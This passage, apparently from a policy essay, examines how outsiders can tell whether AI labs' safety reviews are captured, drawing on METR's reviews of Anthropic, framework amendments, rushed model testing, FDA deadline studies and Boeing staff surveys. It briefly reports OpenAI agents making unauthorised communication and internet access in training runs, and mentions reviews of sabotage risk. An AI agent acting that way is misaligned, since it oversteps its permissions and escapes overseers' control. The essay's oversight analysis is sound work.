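METR judged that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but that its argument didn't establish that conclusion with confidence and that the public text lacked important evidence. An observer of a lab's safety authority should therefore ask separately whether the conclusion is sound, whether the reasons are sound and whether the public text is complete. If she learns only that an outside reviewer "agreed with the decision", she doesn't know whether the reviewer would have accepted the authority's reasons, or whether she would accept them herself if she saw everything.

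Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report. They described the review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers made only minor changes and left their conclusions as they were.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing an unfavourable review to be published when it could have blocked it. But the public can't count the reviews that a company with a veto suppresses, just as it can't count the applications that agencies withdraw from the surveillance court. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored 0%.

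METR's earlier reviews show how criticism can lead a company to revise its reasons publicly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and criticized the strength of some of the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. In both cases METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the original text and another that covered the changes. Each came with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers could therefore trace what the criticism had changed, which they can't do when a company quietly replaces a document.

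### When secrecy is the explanation

Giving outside reviewers deeper access can leave the public with less evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

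Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because a detailed account of how a leading lab uses AI to speed up research would help its rivals do the same, which could make the whole industry more dangerous. But the reason would also be convenient for a company with something to hide, so an observer can't learn much from a redaction alone.

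She can learn more from how the parties handle redactions. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A safety authority could do the same, and let a reviewer with full access state whether the public version gives a more favourable impression than the evidence justifies. Jurkovic and colleagues' remark about the monitoring examples is a statement of this kind. Omissions that repeatedly favoured the lab would be much stronger evidence against it than the amount of redacted text.

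The loss of the redacted evidence is more serious because some of it was open to several interpretations, and METR acknowledged that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should have to rely on its judgment as little as possible. If an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, other scientists can tell whether it did a good job, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out complete openness.

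The same access also supported METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning threshold is useful only if somebody acts when a model crosses it, so disagreement about the threshold can matter even when both sides agree about the present danger.

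### Compliance with a moving standard

An authority can give good reasons for each decision while its standard becomes weaker. Suppose the lab's policy starts with a minimum of 95 blocked attempts out of 100, and the authority lowers it once a year.

| Year | Limit in force | Attempts blocked | Under the limit in force | Under the first limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 97 | Pass | Pass |
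| 2 | 92 | 94 | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 89 | 90 | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 85 | 86 | Pass | Fail |

The last three models would have failed under the first policy, and more than four times as many attacks succeeded in year 4 as in year 1. But an auditor who checked each decision against the policy in force at the time would find four approvals and no violations.

The law can encourage this kind of drift. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own. A developer that expects to break a commitment can avoid the fine by amending its framework first. These fines therefore do the most good when outsiders also track the amendments.

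Stelling and colleagues could track two such cases because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances to a statement that it "may" do so.

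Google DeepMind made its danger thresholds less precise. In version 2.0 of its framework, one threshold covered AI that substantially accelerated AI research, and the framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Outsiders could have argued about whether progress had doubled, but they would find it hard to show that the company had misjudged whether an acceleration was substantial. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know which body to hold responsible.

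OpenAI's framework has also lost a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. OpenAI included this effort in the first version, where it admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' current frameworks on such commitments, no company got more than 10%.

Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind gave a clear justification for its changes. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal procedures, or might have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell such improvements from a weakening of the company's standard.

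In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. This was its most controversial change, and Anthropic published extensive reasoning for it. The reasoning did not satisfy critics such as Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who included the change in a list of actions that cast doubt on what the company stood for. He also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written to supplement the policy, contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

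Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and summarised his defence of both changes as a need for flexibility. Amodei also described the company's broader strategy as raising the industry's standards by showing that a leading company can develop AI responsibly. He said this works far better when the company is at the frontier. A company's promise to stop even if its competitors don't would be hard to reconcile with that strategy, since keeping the promise may lose the company its place at the frontier.

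This position is coherent, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its competitors could adopt it too. Amodei gave better evidence when he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strong biological safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice. Critics can at least test Anthropic's explanation, but they have to guess at xAI's reasons for its amendments.

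Some frameworks allow the standard to change without an amendment because they tie it to what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework permits the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its contribution to the risk would therefore be small.

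Each company can follow such a rule while all of them become less safe. If two labs take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than its rival's latest, the accepted risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and an agreement between the labs would address them better than any single lab's policy.

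A joint lab's authority could limit the damage by publishing separate judgments of how dangerous the model is in absolute terms and how much danger it adds. Outsiders could then see whether the absolute danger was increasing.

### Learning or loosening

A standard that never changed would be a bad sign in a field that moves this fast. If researchers show that the attacks in the test set are less dangerous than previously thought, a sensible authority should lower its limit, say from 95 to 92. To distinguish such changes from loosening under pressure, an observer can look at their direction, their timing, who proposed them and what happened to old cases.

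New knowledge should sometimes make a standard stricter, so if the authority has amended its rules ten times and always in management's favour, that is a reason for suspicion. The reason is weaker than it seems, because an honest safety authority might start out cautious and relax as it learns, like the regulator in Carpenter's model of drug approval. This explanation is less convincing if each new model is much more capable than the last, because each one then brings new uncertainty.

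Stelling and colleagues suggest that unexplained changes are particularly hard to interpret when they come close to an important release. This timing is weak evidence of capture on its own. If the joint lab's authority receives eight submissions a year and spends three weeks on each, with no overlap, one is pending for 24 weeks of the year. About 46% of randomly timed amendments would therefore fall during a review. Even if 90% of the amendments that loosen the standard at captured authorities fell during one, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2, enough to raise an observer's suspicion of capture from 20% to 33%.

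A loosening amendment is much stronger evidence of capture if it turns the pending submission from a failure into a pass. Suppose half of the loosening amendments at captured authorities do this, and 5% of those at honest ones. The ratio is then 10, and the same observer's suspicion of capture rises to 71%. These percentages are invented, and the figure for honest authorities could well be higher, because people often notice a fault in a rule only when a difficult case exposes it. An honest authority can avoid this suspicion by judging the pending submission under the old rule or by openly approving it as an exception. If an authority does neither and also cuts the review short, the evidence of capture is stronger.

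**Who proposed the change.** In a company, management usually writes the standard it will have to meet. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but outsiders seldom learn who first asked for an amendment or how the others responded. A joint lab could publish each proposal beside the wording the authority adopted, and name the body that proposed it. Management will have good ideas, since its staff run the tests and know which ones don't work. Evidence of the authority's independence would come from the management proposals it rejected or rewrote, and from any proposals it made against management's wishes.

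If the authority has really learned that 92 is safe, it should identify the models it held back for scoring 93 or 94 and say that those halts were unnecessary. New knowledge may also show that an earlier approval was a mistake. An authority that changed the limit to let one model through has little reason to reopen past decisions.

Anthropic has done some re-examination of this kind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. The correction was embarrassing and made the company look less safe, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to please management.

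Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports, and listed the change near the start of the August report. Disclosing the change this way is useful, and the change may not have loosened the threshold. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for the same risk, so outsiders have particular reason to check this amendment. The direct way to check is to judge the July models under both the old wording and the new. The amendment made no difference to those models if the result is the same. If they cross the threshold only under the old wording, Anthropic should be able to say what it learned between the two reports.

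## Approvals timed to the schedule

An authority can approve a model that fails its standard, even when the standard hasn't changed, if members run out of time to check the model properly. Whoever controls the schedule can therefore influence decisions without arguing about them. Dates are among the safest parts of the decision record to publish, since they reveal almost nothing about how a model works.

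An observer who has the dates of decisions can look for bunching, where more of them fall just before a deadline or just inside a limit than chance or workload would explain.

### A test for bunching

The observer first plots how long before or after its deadline each decision came. She then estimates how many decisions would have fallen in each week if the deadline had no effect, and measures how far the actual number exceeds that estimate.

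Suppose the joint lab allows eight weeks for a review, and its authority gave 10 of its 24 approvals in the eighth week. If approvals were equally likely in every week, about three would have fallen there. The probability of ten or more would be

Σ C(24, *k*) × (1/8)ᵏ × (7/8)²⁴⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003, adding up *k* = 10 to 24,

where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* approvals out of 24. That is about 3 in 10,000.

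The figure rules out only an even spread of approvals across the weeks, which was never plausible. Members need time to read the reports, request more tests and wait for the team to fix problems, so hardly any careful reviews would end in the first week and many would end in the last. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of honest reviews that would finish in the eighth week anyway.

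| Share of honest reviews ending in week eight | Expected number out of 24 | Chance of ten or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One eighth | 3 | 0.03% |
| One quarter | 6 | 5% |
| One third | 8 | 25% |
| One half | 12 | 85% |

If a third of honest reviews end in the final week, ten approvals in that week are unremarkable. The observer needs a realistic baseline, and the best one is the same authority's behaviour under a different deadline or none. If she has only one set of dates, she can calculate each week's hazard rate, which is the share of submissions pending at the start of the week that the authority approves by the end of it.

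Suppose 15 of the 24 submissions were still pending at the start of week seven. The authority approved three that week, ten of the remaining 12 in week eight, and the last two later. The share of pending submissions approved each week (the hazard rate) jumped from 20% to 83%. If the reviews were just slow, the rate would rise more gradually, so the deadline probably affected the timing. This method only works if reviews can run past the deadline. If the rules forbid late decisions, the authority has to decide every pending case in the last week, whatever its motives.

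The observer can check scores in the same way. If the policy requires safeguards to block 95 of 100 attacks and a suspicious number of models score 95 or 96, the lab may be repeating the test until each model passes. But teams may also stop improving a safeguard once it meets the requirement, so she would need to know how many times the lab ran the test.

### Deadlines at the FDA

The FDA offers unusually good evidence because researchers can compare its decisions before and after Congress introduced deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help the agency hire reviewers, and the agency aims to finish nine in ten reviews by the deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, such as those that significantly improve on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months until Congress reduced it to ten in 1997.

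An agency that missed its targets risked losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff. But a drug that was already late could no longer count towards those targets, so reviewers had much less reason to hurry it.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated monthly hazard rates of approval from 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Among priority drugs submitted under the new law, the rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, drugs were less likely to be approved in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

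For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the limit was twelve months and in the tenth month when it was ten. The drop after the tenth month was not statistically significant. Still, the peak moved when Congress changed the deadline, which natural finishing times can't easily explain.

The claim that the hurried approvals were worse is more controversial. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons and new "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, as serious problems.

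The FDA objected immediately. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the agency said its own approval dates differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation centre, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If that is right, approvals near the deadline are the normal result of review rather than a sign that something went wrong.

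Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the new figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% (roughly 13) later had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% (roughly 11) of 226 others. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many.

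The correction reduced a nearly fivefold difference to a threefold one. It didn't remove the disagreement about timing, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data were approved near the deadline, far from a vast majority.

The 2012 study used a larger sample of 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the margin of error for the second figure is wide, from about 1.5 to 32, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

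Two later studies reached different conclusions. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted safety announcements as well as withdrawals and warnings, and found that near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of such events. But a study by FDA officials, described by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, looked at more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict later warnings or withdrawals. Only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received warnings, so that study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

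The link between hurried approvals and later problems is probably real, though Carpenter's early figures may have overstated it. None of these studies assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and a drug might reach its deadline because it was difficult to judge.

Downing and colleagues also found that reviews shorter than 200 days were followed by fewer than half as many safety events as longer ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about deadlines, because a short review may mean that the evidence was clear, whereas a decision just before the deadline may mean that the reviewers still had questions. An observer of a lab's safety authority should therefore ask whether the members stopped because they had finished or because time had run out, rather than treat a fast review as a bad one.

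Haste may do the most harm at the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that deadlines made the agency rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about doses and dangers. An AI lab's equivalent would be the conditions on a release, such as who may use the model and what the lab must monitor. An observer might therefore find signs of haste in vague or missing conditions, even when approval was correct.

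### Why a deadline can lower the standard without a captor

Carpenter had earlier modeled a drug regulator that learns as it reviews. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) extends that model by giving the regulator a bonus for deciding on time.

As the deadline approaches, the regulator weighs the value of more evidence against the bonus it would lose by waiting. Suppose it normally approves a product once it puts the chance of serious harm below 5%, but would accept up to 7% to earn the bonus. Just before the deadline, it approves products between 5% and 7% that would ordinarily need more study. After the deadline, it can no longer earn the bonus, so the limit returns to 5%.

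In this model, bunching and a higher error rate have the same cause, and both can occur even if nobody wants a particular product approved. Carpenter and Grimmer found that the error rate rises with the size of the bonus, in some cases exponentially. Officials who set a deadline may therefore be unable to predict how many bad approvals will come with faster ones. The model's regulator doesn't bargain with those officials or adapt to them. A real agency might do either, and so learn to avoid some of the harm.

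Worse outcomes among hurried approvals would show that haste did damage, but they would not prove capture. An observer would still have to find out who set the deadline and why. The FDA's deadlines came from an open bargain among Congress, the agency, drug companies and patient groups, and some of the people who wanted faster approvals may have been among those harmed. A lab's management, by contrast, could set a tight deadline in private for a model it particularly wanted to release. NASA's decisions before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia are well-known cases of schedule pressure from inside an organisation.

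### Surges before the holidays

Approvals can cluster even where no formal deadline exists. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States since 1980 and 4,871 in the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly over the year, about 8.5% would fall in December. The actual share was 15.1% in the United States and 21.1% in the other jurisdictions.

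Regulators also approved more drugs at the end of each month. In the United States, the last ten days had 45.5% more approvals than other ten-day periods, and elsewhere they had 50.5% more. Approvals surged in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

Cohen and colleagues attribute these surges to "desk-clearing", in which reviewers want to finish outstanding work before a natural break and check it less carefully as a result. The surges can't come from the formal time limits, which run from the date of each application and differ between countries. They also don't look like the result of an annual quota, at least in the United States, where the FDA counts its output by a financial year that ends in September.

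Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both American and European data. With the full set of controls, the American estimate is only marginally significant. Drugs approved in the last ten days of the month also had more reported adverse effects. December drugs had more in years when regulators left a larger share of their approvals to December. In the United States, a share nine percentage points higher went with about 10% more reported adverse effects per December drug.

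Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure because popular drugs produce more of them, but Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States after adjusting for the size of the drug's market. They also found evidence against two other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, so regulators didn't seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others, so companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a lenient December review.

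By a rough calculation, hurried December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. A 20% increase for the December drugs gives about 18,500 extra reports, of which about 7.6% would be deaths. Less conservative assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. Both estimates are valid only if the drugs caused the reported deaths, and they leave out the patients who benefited from earlier access. If regulators are generally too cautious, a more lenient review might do good overall, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December.

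Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers clear their desks by approving drugs rather than rejecting them because an approval is visible and pleases both companies and patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A regulator also gets little credit for preventing a disaster. The members of a lab's safety authority would have similar incentives, since everyone at the lab would notice a postponed launch.

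Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or put approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them after the holiday. The second remedy would also help an AI lab detect rushed decisions. If members often change their minds when they reconsider December approvals in January, they decided too quickly the first time. If they never do, the surge was probably harmless, unless they have been captured and would approve the model in any month.

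### Shortened testing at AI companies

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, which it had released that May. A new set of tests for catastrophic risks took one week. According to three sources cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, members of the safety team felt pressure to finish these tests in time for a launch date that the company's leaders had chosen.

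OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said, according to the Sun Journal's version of the story. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, Windows Central reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, three months after the launch, gives a more favourable account. OpenAI wrote that it thoroughly evaluates new models and builds in safeguards before releasing them. Its rules at the time allowed it to release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place.

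The party is weak evidence of captured assent, because a company with a sound safety process might also book a venue in advance and cancel it if a test went badly. The sources' account of the pressure is more worrying, because the testers thought they had too little time. But the approval would be captured assent only if OpenAI would have released GPT-4o even after a "high" rating, and the reports don't establish that. A rushed test can also produce a false "medium" rating without anyone intending it.

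In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for the earlier GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and that the testing had also become less thorough.

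A shorter test period has several innocent explanations. A company can automate tests that people used to run by hand, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need fewer new ones. These explain the shorter period better than they explain the testers' complaint about thoroughness. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, a commercial motive that would affect honest companies too. The reports are therefore good evidence that competition had reduced the time for checking, but much weaker evidence that anyone had captured the people who did it.

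Events at OpenAI in 2026 show that a company can be late to understand its AI agents' behaviour even when it doesn't shorten a test. In May, engineers noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access by agents in the company's training runs and evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI didn't understand the wider significance of this activity until an audit in July. An authority that approved a model between those dates might have met every deadline without knowing the most important fact about the company's agents.

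### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish two numbers for every new generation of models. "Time to build" runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. "Time to check" is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with contents set in advance. They avoid calling it "time to understand" because a review can end on schedule without anyone fully understanding the model.

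No particular ratio between the clocks is safe, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality, as the FDA's shorter reviews also suggest. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a widening gap as a warning of what they call review debt, in which a lab trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems of the last one.

A review backlog can build up quickly. Suppose a lab finishes a model every eight weeks, and its only review team needs ten weeks for each. The second model waits two weeks for its review to begin, the third waits four, and the sixth waits ten. By then the lab has finished the seventh. The authority then has to delay releases, hire more reviewers, or approve models that nobody has finished checking. If hiring is slow, management will probably prefer the last option.

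Each lab should therefore also publish, in advance, a rule stating what it must complete before the next important step. The rule might require particular tests, an investigation of serious incidents, and an explicit decision to accept any remaining uncertainty. Outsiders could then check whether the lab had kept to the rule, which is more useful than arguing whether nine weeks was long enough.

A lab could manipulate its measurements of both building time and checking time. It might start counting building time late or stop early. If a model took 40 weeks to build and eight to check, the ratio of building to checking time would be five to one, but a lab that counted only the last 12 weeks of training could report 1.5 to one. Its reviewers might declare a review complete without understanding the model, or somebody might define the review too narrowly to include the difficult questions.

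To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an independent supervisor keep the clocks, store the raw logs and audit a sample of decisions. An independent body would define what counts as a completed review, and the lab could not set deadlines for reviewers. The building clock would record each stage of training separately, and the supervisor would publish any change to the counting rules. A lab without such a supervisor could still publish its own numbers and definitions, and disclose that it took the measurements itself.

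Some kinds of haste would not show up even in an accurate record of how long a review took. An authority might spend eight weeks on a review but receive the decisive test result the evening before it voted. The record should therefore also give the date members received each important piece of evidence. If they routinely approved models within a day of receiving hundreds of pages, the length of the whole review would be very weak evidence of careful consideration.

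### Separating pressure from workload

Bunching at a lab has at least three possible causes. Careful reviews may take most of the time available, overworked members may rush to clear a backlog, or management may press for approval in time for a launch. The table shows what an observer would expect in each case.

| Observation | Careful but slow reviews | Overworked members | Management pressure |
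| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When approvals peak | Late in the review | Before review deadlines, holidays and other breaks | Before planned launches |
| Halts close to a launch | About as common as in similar cases | Possibly fewer | Very rare |
| Launch dates after a serious finding | Move | Usually move | Stay the same |
| Later problems with hurried approvals | No more than usual | More | More |

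The timing of the peak in approvals can show whether members are responding to launches or to review deadlines only if the two fall on different dates. Suppose management plans three launches for the fifth, seventh and ninth weeks after submission. If the approvals arrive just before each launch, the members are responding to the launch rather than to an eight-week review limit. The lab would have to record the planned launch date when the team submits the model, because otherwise it might have chosen the date after learning when the authority would finish.

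Neither Carpenter and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues had usable dates for rejected drugs, so they couldn't tell whether rejections bunched as well. A lab's authority could avoid this problem by publishing the dates of its halts. Suppose it halts 30% of submissions when the launch is more than a month away, but none of ten when it is within a week. If the halt rate in that last week were still 30%, the chance of no halts in ten submissions would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

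This result would justify a closer look, but the two groups may not be comparable. By the week before a launch, a team has often fixed the problems that members found earlier, so even an independent authority should have fewer reasons to halt the model. The observer should compare submissions that are at the same stage of review and have similar unresolved problems, but differ in how close they are to launch. If the authority halts a model for a weakness in March but accepts the same weakness in June, five days before a launch, workload is a less convincing explanation, particularly if the members had few other cases in June.

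Launch dates that never move are easier for outsiders to notice. Suppose an independent authority would delay one launch in five and a captured one would delay one in 50. The probability that 12 launches in a row happen on time is about 7% with the independent authority and 78% with the captured one. Such a streak is therefore about 11 times as likely under capture, and seeing it would raise an observer's estimated probability of capture from 20% to 74%.

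But a sensible lab may leave room for delays in its schedule. If it always allows an extra month, an independent authority might delay only one launch in 20. The same 12 on-time launches would then raise the observer's suspicion only to 27%. She should therefore look at what happened when a review uncovered a serious problem late. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed that a grave enough danger could change its schedule, although outsiders don't know who made the change.

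Safety problems would take longer to emerge, and 24 approvals are too few for a useful comparison. At the corrected FDA rates, ten hurried approvals would lead to about 1.5 serious problems on average, and the other 14 to 0.7. An authority could easily have one problem in each group, or none at all, whether or not haste had affected its decisions.

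## Staff surveys and testimony

An employee who was in the room may know things that the decision record leaves out, such as why the authority approved a model two days before its launch, that the team left a bad test result out of its submission, or that a manager drafted the members' reasons. Staff who have watched the members work sometimes also have a fair idea of what the members would have done with a worse model.

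Staff answers are hard to interpret. An employee may play down what she saw because she fears for her job or owns shares in the lab. Another may exaggerate because she was passed over for promotion or holds stricter views than her colleagues. An observer therefore needs to know how the answers were collected as well as what they were.

### Boeing's authorized representatives

The aircraft maker Boeing has something close to an internal safety authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets certain Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, certify aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

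In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees about "undue pressure", and more than 520 responded. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, 39% of respondents (about 200 people) believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it in more than one situation. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

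Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower. Boeing had not included it in the documents it gave Congress, according to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*. When a member of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. This is compatible with the other results, since an employee can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

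The survey is good evidence that many representatives felt pressure before either crash, and that Boeing could have known this. It is much weaker evidence about the 737 MAX, because it covered employees working on a range of airliners. The committee's discussion of the survey also gives no response rate. Respondents named high workload, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role among the causes. These can all occur without anyone trying to steer a decision, and a representative who feels pressure may still resist it.

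The percentages are little help in judging a particular approval. In August 2017, for example, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert on the MAX, which tells pilots that two sensors disagree, worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing put off the repair until 2020, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing and the FAA have both argued that the alert wasn't critical to safety, so the representative may have made an honest judgment. But faulty data from these sensors contributed to both crashes, and the committee took the delay very seriously. An investigator would have to ask the representative whether they were among those who felt pressed.

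The FAA eventually pursued the wider problem. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in June 2019 and March 2020, well after the survey and the crashes, the agency sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure.

### Scientists at the FDA

Unlike Boeing's survey of its own staff, a 2006 survey of FDA staff was run by outsiders. The American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and a partner organisation sent 38 questions to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies, a response rate of 17%. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that 18% of the respondents to whom the question applied agreed that they had been asked, "for non-scientific reasons", to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information or their conclusions in an FDA document.

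That comes to about 150 people, since nearly a fifth of respondents said the question didn't apply to them. If every scientist who ignored the survey would have disagreed with the statement, the true share of those contacted who agreed with it was about 2.5%. If they would all have agreed, it was 86%. Neither extreme is likely, but the low response rate leaves the true share very uncertain. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and frightened ones less likely. The result is therefore much better evidence that such requests happened than of how common they were.

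The group repeated the survey in 2011, sending 33 questions to 7,043 people. It again received 997 replies, a response rate of 14%. Of these respondents, 105, or 10%, reported frequent or occasional requests from agency decision makers to exclude or alter information. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18% reported in 2006, which included people who seldom received such requests. Without them, the 2006 figure would have been about 7% of respondents. The wording had also changed, since the later question counted only requests from decision makers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* offers better evidence of improvement. It reported that 25% more respondents than in 2006 thought the agency was protecting public health effectively. The two groups of respondents had similar backgrounds, although different kinds of people may still have chosen to reply.

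By 2018 staff surveys were getting too few replies to be of much use. The Union of Concerned Scientists sent its survey to 9,378 people at the FDA and got 354 replies, a response rate of 3.8%. Even if everyone who replied had given the same answer, it would have shown the views of fewer than one in 25 of the people contacted.

None of these figures measures capture directly. A manager who tells a scientist to remove a conclusion may be acting for a drug company or a politician, or may think the conclusion is wrong. The scientist decides whether the request was "inappropriate". Written answers can be more useful than ticked boxes, because a scientist who names the drug, the meeting and the deleted paragraph gives investigators something to check. In 2006, about half the respondents answered an essay question, on subjects that included interference and its effects on public health.

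### When nobody complains

Many people complained at both Boeing and the FDA. If a lab's staff don't complain, an observer has to decide whether they have nothing to complain about or are afraid to. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this problem as a game with three players. In a lab, the players could be a board that can order an investigation, a manager who may be pressing the safety authority to approve models, and an employee who knows whether this is happening.

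The game has four steps:

1. The board commits to how often it will investigate after a complaint, and how often without one.
2. The manager decides whether to misbehave, and threatens to punish the employee if an investigation begins.
3. The employee decides whether to complain. The manager can't see her message.
4. The board investigates or doesn't, and the manager carries out the threat if it applies.

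Suppose the board investigates after every complaint, and only then. An investigation then proves to the manager that the employee complained, so the manager can threaten her with severe retaliation if one takes place. She stays silent, the board never investigates, and the manager never has to punish anyone. An outsider would see no complaints and no retaliation, as in a well-run lab.

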